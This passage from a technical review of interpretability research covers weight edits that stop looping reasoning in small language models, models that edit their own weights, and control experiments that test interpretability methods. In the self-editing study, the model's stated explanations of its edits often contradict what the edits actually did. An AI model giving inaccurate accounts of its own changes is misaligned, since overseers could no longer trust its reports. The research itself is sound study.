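All three edits shrank the final norm, a rescaling step just before the unembedding. They also made "Wait" less likely and the token that ends the reasoning more likely. In the 50-pass edit, Claude multiplied the vocabulary vectors of four variants of "Wait" by 0.7 and the vector of the end-of-reasoning token by 1.25, which scales their logits by the same factors. In the 10-pass edit, a fault in Kundu's software kept Claude from saving changes to the vocabulary, so Claude weakened "Wait" through the output matrices of the last four layers, which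 meant changing far more weights.

| Version | MATH-500 | Answers that reach the limit | Answers that end in a loop | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 93% | 90% | none |
| 10 passes | 51.4% | 39% | 4% | 18.5 million |
| 25 passes | 55.2% | 29% | 1% | 8,192 |
| 50 passes | 58.1% | 33% | 7% | 6,144 |
| Norm × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 77% | 28% | 1,024 |
| Norm × 0.68 only | 20.9% | 79% | 54% | 1,024 |

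Claude beat Astra's best reported score with only ten passes, though there was only one run per budget. The last two rows control for the change to the norm, which has the same effect as raising the temperature.

### Why shrinking the norm raises the temperature

The final norm brings the last vector to a standard size and multiplies each of its 1,024 numbers by a trained gain. Only the unembedding uses the result, so multiplying every gain by *s* multiplies every logit *z* by *s*. Kundu's software then subtracts the presence penalty of 1.5 from tokens that have already appeared and divides by the temperature of 0.6:

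```
(s·z − 1.5) / 0.6  =  (z − 1.5/s) / (0.6/s)

s = 0.6:    temperature 1.0,   penalty 2.5
s = 0.68:   temperature 0.88,  penalty 2.2
```

Suppose a copied token leads its only competitor by 2.5 logits after the penalty. At a temperature of 0.6, the copied token has 98 percent of the probability. That exceeds the top-p cut-off of 95 percent, so the competitor is excluded and the model has to copy. At a temperature of 1.0, the copied token has 92 percent, and the competitor stays available. Over a long loop, the model is likely to leave eventually, even if the chance at each token is small.

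Kundu measured this effect separately by testing the model with only the norm changed. He had to edit the weights to do this because the software caps the presence penalty at 2. The norm change alone accounted for 28 to 35 percent of the gain on MATH-500 and about half of the gain on GSM8K. It accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval, where the changes to "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning token added no measurable gain.

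The control also shows why a higher temperature isn't enough. With the norm at 0.6, the share of answers that ended in a loop fell from 90 to 28 percent, but 77 percent still ran to the limit. The model mostly stopped repeating itself word for word but rambled on without finishing. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' view that raising the temperature reduces looping without fixing its cause.

### What the repaired model could already do

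The improvement depends heavily on the sampling settings. In Kundu's test at a temperature of 1.0, the unedited model scored 19.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 7.8 percent in a similar run at 0.6, so an edit had less to repair. Goworek and colleagues relay Pyke's criticism that the gain from Astra's edit "shrinks sharply under other sampling settings".

Switching off the written reasoning is an even simpler remedy. Syed found that the unedited model then gets 41.0 percent of MATH-500 right. Astra's version, with reasoning on, scored 52.1 percent when Syed reran it and counted only finished answers. The decoding methods differed, but the scores suggest that the edit gained about ten points over the best use of the original model, rather than the headline figure of forty. Astra's version also needed about 22,000 tokens per answer, and it scored 6.7 percent when Syed counted only answers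 finished within 4,096 tokens.

An experiment outside mathematics supports the same conclusion. In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, Sato (2026) had Claude edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and compared 600 pairs of responses to biology problems. The edited versions repeated 1,044 Python calls, compared with 1,834 for the original. In 64 pairs, only the edited version gave a technically correct answer. In 36 of these, the original had computed the right value but failed to submit it properly.

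Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model, was the control in both studies. Because it rarely loops, an edit could help it only by improving its mathematics, and none did. Astra's edits moved its MATH-500 score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent, while Claude's moved it from 9.2 to 8.3 percent, a change within the noise. The news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that a targeted edit could remove.

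### One fault, repaired in many places

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra three times from the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B, and it found a different repair each time. All three repairs edited the MLP block of layer 23, the last layer, but they varied greatly in size and effect. One changed 1,023 weights and raised the MATH-500 score by 29.5 points. Another changed more than a million weights and raised it by only 5 points, while the third changed almost two million and raised it by 27.3.

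Syed used ordinary gradient training but allowed only a small number of weights to change, choosing those with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers. Most of these weights were at the other end of the network, in layers 0 to 2.

| Repair | Where | Weights changed | MATH-500 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, original study | MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9% → 48.1% |
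| Claude, Kundu | Final norm and vocabulary vectors | 6,144 | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| Astra, Hu and colleagues | MLP block of layer 23 | 1,023 | 8.4% → 37.8% |
| Gradient training, Syed | Mostly layers 0 to 2 | 1,398 | 15.4% → 42.9% |

The last row comes from tests with a limit of 4,096 tokens and no presence penalty, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

Syed's edit works quite differently from Astra's. It concentrates on four activations that hardly vary from token to token. One of them, in layer 2, averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Adding Δ to the vector that this activation writes therefore adds almost the same vector, −2.69 Δ, at every position in every text. To check whether adding constant vectors could account for the repair, Syed trained a version of the edit restricted to the four activations, then replaced it with three fixed vectors, one per layer.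 On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5 percent, the trained version 42.7 percent, and the unedited model with the fixed vectors added 45.8 percent.

*Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits* (Fischetti, 2026) found a nearly constant push in layers 15 and 19 as well. Fischetti examined an automated method that computes a loop direction and then solves an optimisation problem, meant to push looping tokens and leave productive ones alone. In layer 15, the solution pushed looping tokens by 0.79 and productive ones by 0.70, so it barely distinguished between them. Fischetti then replaced the optimisation with a simple rule that picks the eight neurons with the steadiest activations. On 1,000 maths problems, the two versions scored 67.0 and 67.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the unedited model, so an edit can evidently stop loops without detecting them.

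Repairs to the first layers, the middle layers, the last layer and the output have all reduced the loops. It therefore seems more likely that the loops depend on a balance that can be upset from many places than that they have a single source. Two of the repairs work better together. Astra's edit scored 52.1 percent and Syed's largest edit, at half strength, scored 46.7 percent, but the combination scored 62.2 percent. Syed chose the best of three strengths on the test problems, though the second-best also beat Astra's edit by 7.7 points.

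The choice of weights isn't always important either. When Syed trained 1,398 randomly placed weights, the model hardly improved, scoring 16.3 percent. With 139,750 random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, it scored 43.4 percent, about the same as with positions chosen by gradient. Wang and Veitch similarly found that editing activations at random locations could work as well as editing them at the supposed source. Ahmed adds that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding.

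Syed took finished answers from a model with the gradient edit and calculated the probability that the unedited model would have given the end-of-reasoning token at the point where the reasoning ended. The probability was above one half in 94 percent of cases. So the unedited model can end its reasoning when the text has reached a conclusion, but it rarely gets that far. To test whether a particular direction starts the loops, a researcher could add it to a response that is going well and see whether the model begins to repeat itself.

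### Models that edit themselves

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose changes to its own weights. A fixed program tested each proposal on practice problems and kept those that led to more correct answers. The best resulting models scored 62.2 percent on GSM8K, up from 11.8, and 32.2 percent on MATH-500, up from 7.0. One model that changed only 16 numbers reached 24.2 percent on MATH-500. Almost every newly correct answer was to a question the original model had never finished answering.

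The model's explanations were rarely related to these gains. According to its explanation, the most successful first-round proposal on GSM8K undid a multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by nearly the same number. The full explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." The first layer received 62 percent of the model's valid edits when the list of weights was in layer order, but only 2.9 percent when the list was shuffled.

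Random edits under the same rules did as well on GSM8K, with a best score of 32.8 percent compared with 31.9 percent for the model's own proposals from a shuffled list. On MATH-500, random search with the same budget found no improvement, while the model reached 17.3 percent, so its proposals were somewhat better than chance on the harder test. But the selection program accounted for much of the improvement, and the best scores come from the luckiest of many runs. Runs that Ling and colleagues chose in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

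Fan and colleagues gave four Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights, the ability to run code and 20 forward passes, and only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, improved itself. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew all of its edits after they failed. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than either, submitting a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. In eight sessions with an extra check before submission, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit five times, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. Fewer of its answers then ran out of tokens, so part of this gain may again come from stopping loops.

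Fan and colleagues also deliberately damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model. They overwrote eight rows of one MLP output matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual weights, and the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It located the matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows without seeing the originals, and the copy then solved 33 percent of the problems. Because the researchers had created the fault, they could check both that the repair worked and that the model had found the right place.

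## How well the explanations survive controls, and how researchers judge the field

When an error arose in training, researchers can't check an explanation against a known source, as Fan and colleagues could with the fault they created. They can still apply a method where it should fail, such as to a network that has learned nothing, and check that it does.

### Readable features in networks with random weights

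Ferrando and colleagues found their unknown-name feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. For an activation vector *x* and a dictionary of feature directions W_dec, it computes

```
z   =  f(W_enc x + b_enc)       strengths of the features, mostly zero
x'  =  W_dec z + b_dec          reconstruction; each column of W_dec is one feature's direction

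loss  =  |x − x'|²  +  λ · sum of the strengths
```

The second term favours short descriptions. In the two-dimensional stream with the names Anna, Ben and Cara, the vector (−1, 1.73) is twice Ben's vector. A dictionary of names describes it with one feature at strength 2, while a dictionary of left, right, up and down needs two features with a total strength of 2.73. Researchers hope that the dictionary that gives the shortest descriptions for a real model also contains the features that the model uses.

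Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well people or language models can describe its features. In a test called fuzzing, a language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it. It then uses the description to predict whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activated the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they had replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The trained version had an advantage in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector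 every time it appeared, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance.

A likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. The token "dog" starts from the same vector each time, and enough of that vector remains after the random layers for an autoencoder to find a "dog" feature, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues supported this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. This suggests that the trained models had more abstract features, although the standard scores did not reflect the difference.

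A network with random weights can't answer questions, so none of its features can explain a right answer, yet some of them can still be described well. A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature helps to produce a right answer.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features in data where those features are known. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were those active most often.

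In a test on real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained only part of the autoencoder and kept the rest at, or close to, randomly chosen values.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions let each direction move away from its random starting point until their cosine similarity fell to 0.8. At that point, the direction can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. High scores for this version may therefore partly reflect real learning. The researchers' main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because scores that barely change when most of a direction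 is random are not enough to establish that the direction is right.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Many different explanations of the same network can also pass a method's tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

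They found 85 circuits that gave the right output for every input with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, about 45,500 in all. An invented neuron shows how there can be so many:

| Inputs A, B | Neuron's activation | On above 0.3 | On above 0.55 | On above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
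| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reading** | | A or B | A | A and B |

The activations fit all three readings, and later neurons may allow a consistent story for more than one of them.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons and compared the outputs. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

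As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

XOR has only four input combinations, so researchers have few chances to rule anything out. The circuit test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to work alone to pass. The damaging masks of Bushnaq and colleagues would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Stricter tests seem less likely to eliminate the 159 matches, which had already survived interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

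### Interventions that open an unused path

Activation patching seems to avoid such ambiguity because it changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

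```
hidden units  =  (x, 0, x)
output        =  0 · h1  +  2 · h2  +  1 · h3  =  x
```

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
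| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Units 1 and 2 completely | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 works as well as patching the unit that carries the signal. The two runs differ along unit 1, but the patch spreads that difference over both units. This switches on unit 2, which no normal input does.

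The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in a chosen way. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed.

| What they patched | MLP block of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
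|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The trained direction without its inert part | 14% | 128% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching just one direction inside the block cut that lead by almost half. Removing the direction's inert part, which corresponds to unit 1 in the example, eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and other experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

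Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a rank-one edit to the weights. An edit like ROME's could therefore work through a dormant path even if the edited layer never stored the fact. This may be why causal tracing predicted so poorly where edits succeed.

Some researchers dispute the word "illusion". In the toy network, rotating the coordinates of the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Méloux and colleagues report a reply from Wu and others that a direction found with DAS is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model.

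### When a part does more than the whole

The DAS result for the MLP block has an odd feature, which is that part of the block had a larger effect than all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. They prove that if a change in activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to respond linearly. The toy network is linear, so the sum is exact:

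```
whole change:         (2,  0, 2)   →   output +2

halfway direction:    (1,  1, 0)   →   output +2
its perpendicular:    (1, −1, 0)   →   output −2
unit 3:               (0,  0, 2)   →   output +2
```

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the output in the opposite direction. The part is not necessarily a purer version of the concept researchers are looking for.

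A common way to train DAS rewards larger effects without limit. A direction trained this way just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the review itself did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the real effect of replacing the review, most of the excess disappeared. They saw the same pattern just before the output in fourteen models. Inside the networks, directions trained with the first objective had strong effects even where patching the complete state had no significant effect.

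Someone who finds a direction that changes the model's output from "have" to "has" should also patch the whole activation at the same place. If that barely changes the output, the model probably doesn't use that direction to produce "have".

### Ablation releases what was already there

Ablation tends to err in the opposite way, making an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts that it could answer. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts.

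When researchers replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 4 to the logit of "have" might lower that logit by only 1.2, so a researcher could easily dismiss the head.

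Part of the compensation here comes from components that stop suppressing the answer, whereas Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes by which the model can still retrieve the fact.

It looks as if the network notices the damage and repairs itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. Then they varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured how much later components contributed:

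```
contribution(s)  =  own  +  γ s

s = 1: normal signal      s = 0: halfway between true and false      s = −1: signal of the opposite statement
```

Suppose a component contributes 0.5 on its own and has a γ of −1.5. At full signal it contributes −1, so it opposes the verdict. At half signal it contributes −0.25, and at zero it contributes 0.5. A researcher who compared only full signal with zero would see the component switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might conclude that it had become active as a backup. The half-signal measurement shows that the component responds at a constant rate, because its contribution rises by 0.75 each time the signal drops by half of its full value.

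Of the 81 later components that could respond, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights with a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three signal strengths and tested it at others, where the typical error was at most 9 percent of the component's range. The size of γ also correlated with how well a component's input weights matched the output vectors of the main neurons (0.73 for all models together), so the weights could be used to partly predict which components would compensate.

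That correlation is less informative than it seems, because the same match predicted a component's ordinary contribution about as well. The researchers also chose components whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and studied mainly one task. Within those limits, the result suggests that weakening a component in several steps, instead of only removing it, would be a simple improvement to ablation experiments.

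### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on common tasks and models. One half of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. The researchers keep the circuit, replace everything else with activations from a different prompt and calculate

```
faithfulness  =  (lead with the circuit − lead with everything replaced) / (lead in the full model − lead with everything replaced)
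```

If the right answer leads by 3 logits in the full model, by 2.4 with the circuit and by 0 with everything replaced, faithfulness is 0.8. The final score averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. The method with the best overall results estimates from gradients how much each connection matters. These are its scores for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Task | Best overall method | Random circuits |
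|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Simple multiple-choice questions | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| School science, easier | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| School science, harder | 0.22 | 0.74 |

These scores clearly separate a real method from a random one, unlike the autoencoder scores. However, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. Mueller and colleagues therefore built a model with a known circuit and tested whether methods ranked its true connections above the others. The same method scored 0.71 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.44 for random circuits.

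The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model holds a particular intermediate result. The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers.

| Intermediate result | DAS | Plain neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
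| Carried 1 in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

The autoencoder features did no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on. The methods may have scored low on the carried 1 because these models add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding components with unstable effects. Nonlinear methods brought substantial gains in locating intermediate results. Those gains may be misleading, because a flexible enough method might compute the intermediate result itself instead of finding it in the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar worry about linear methods, which can be more accurate than the network they are meant to explain.

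The benchmark has a more basic gap for recurring errors. Mueller and colleagues excluded every question the model answered wrongly from the tests of intermediate results, so a high score on those tests is evidence only about how a model reaches correct answers.

### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, list open problems at each step of explaining a network. So people at rival laboratories broadly agree about what is unsolved, though they disagree more about what to do next.

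In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability after finding progress towards full reverse engineering disappointing. They propose starting from a concrete safety problem, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks where success is easy to check. The benchmark results support trying simple methods first, since plain neurons matched or beat the more elaborate autoencoder features.

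Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing to pursue full reverse engineering. A fix that works for unknown reasons can fail when conditions change, and understanding the cause should show where the fix will hold. The repairs to looping models, for example, worked but did not show what started the loops. Gao's best evidence is that researchers can now find circuits small enough to check by hand. The main weakness is that these circuits come from small models trained specially for the purpose.

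In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a target between these positions, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The controls from 2026 address a more basic question, whether the tools measure what researchers think they measure. Jacob Hilton's very low estimate of how much researchers understand about top models also suggests that the target is far away, though detecting most problems might not require understanding most of a model.

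### Naming, predicting and ruling out

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three achievements as one: identifying what a component responds to, predicting how a model will behave, and showing that the model will never behave in a certain way.

Naming what each component responds to has the most support. Tigges and colleagues had some success at replacing neurons' activations with ones simulated from written descriptions. This test is better evidence than a fuzzing score because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. A random network could hardly pass it, since it has no useful predictions to damage. But naming components doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

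There is good evidence that the explanations predict behavior in narrow settings. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted worked at new signal strengths, and the decompiled Breakout programs matched their networks in every state tested. Méloux and colleagues note that, from a pragmatic point of view, it may not matter if several explanations predict equally well. It can matter once someone changes the network, as it did for the Clock and Pizza networks.

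Showing that a model never behaves in some way is much harder, because the claim covers every possible input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test with 100,000 random prompts would miss it about 90 percent of the time. Examining the network could help if researchers knew what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder may well miss a feature that is rarely active, as most did in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. A direction that is inactive on all the test prompts may also have a strong effect if another input activates it.

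Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every input, but only for small transformers with an exactly defined task. In a large language model, researchers can sometimes show that a mechanism for a bad answer exists. If they search and find none, the model may still have one.
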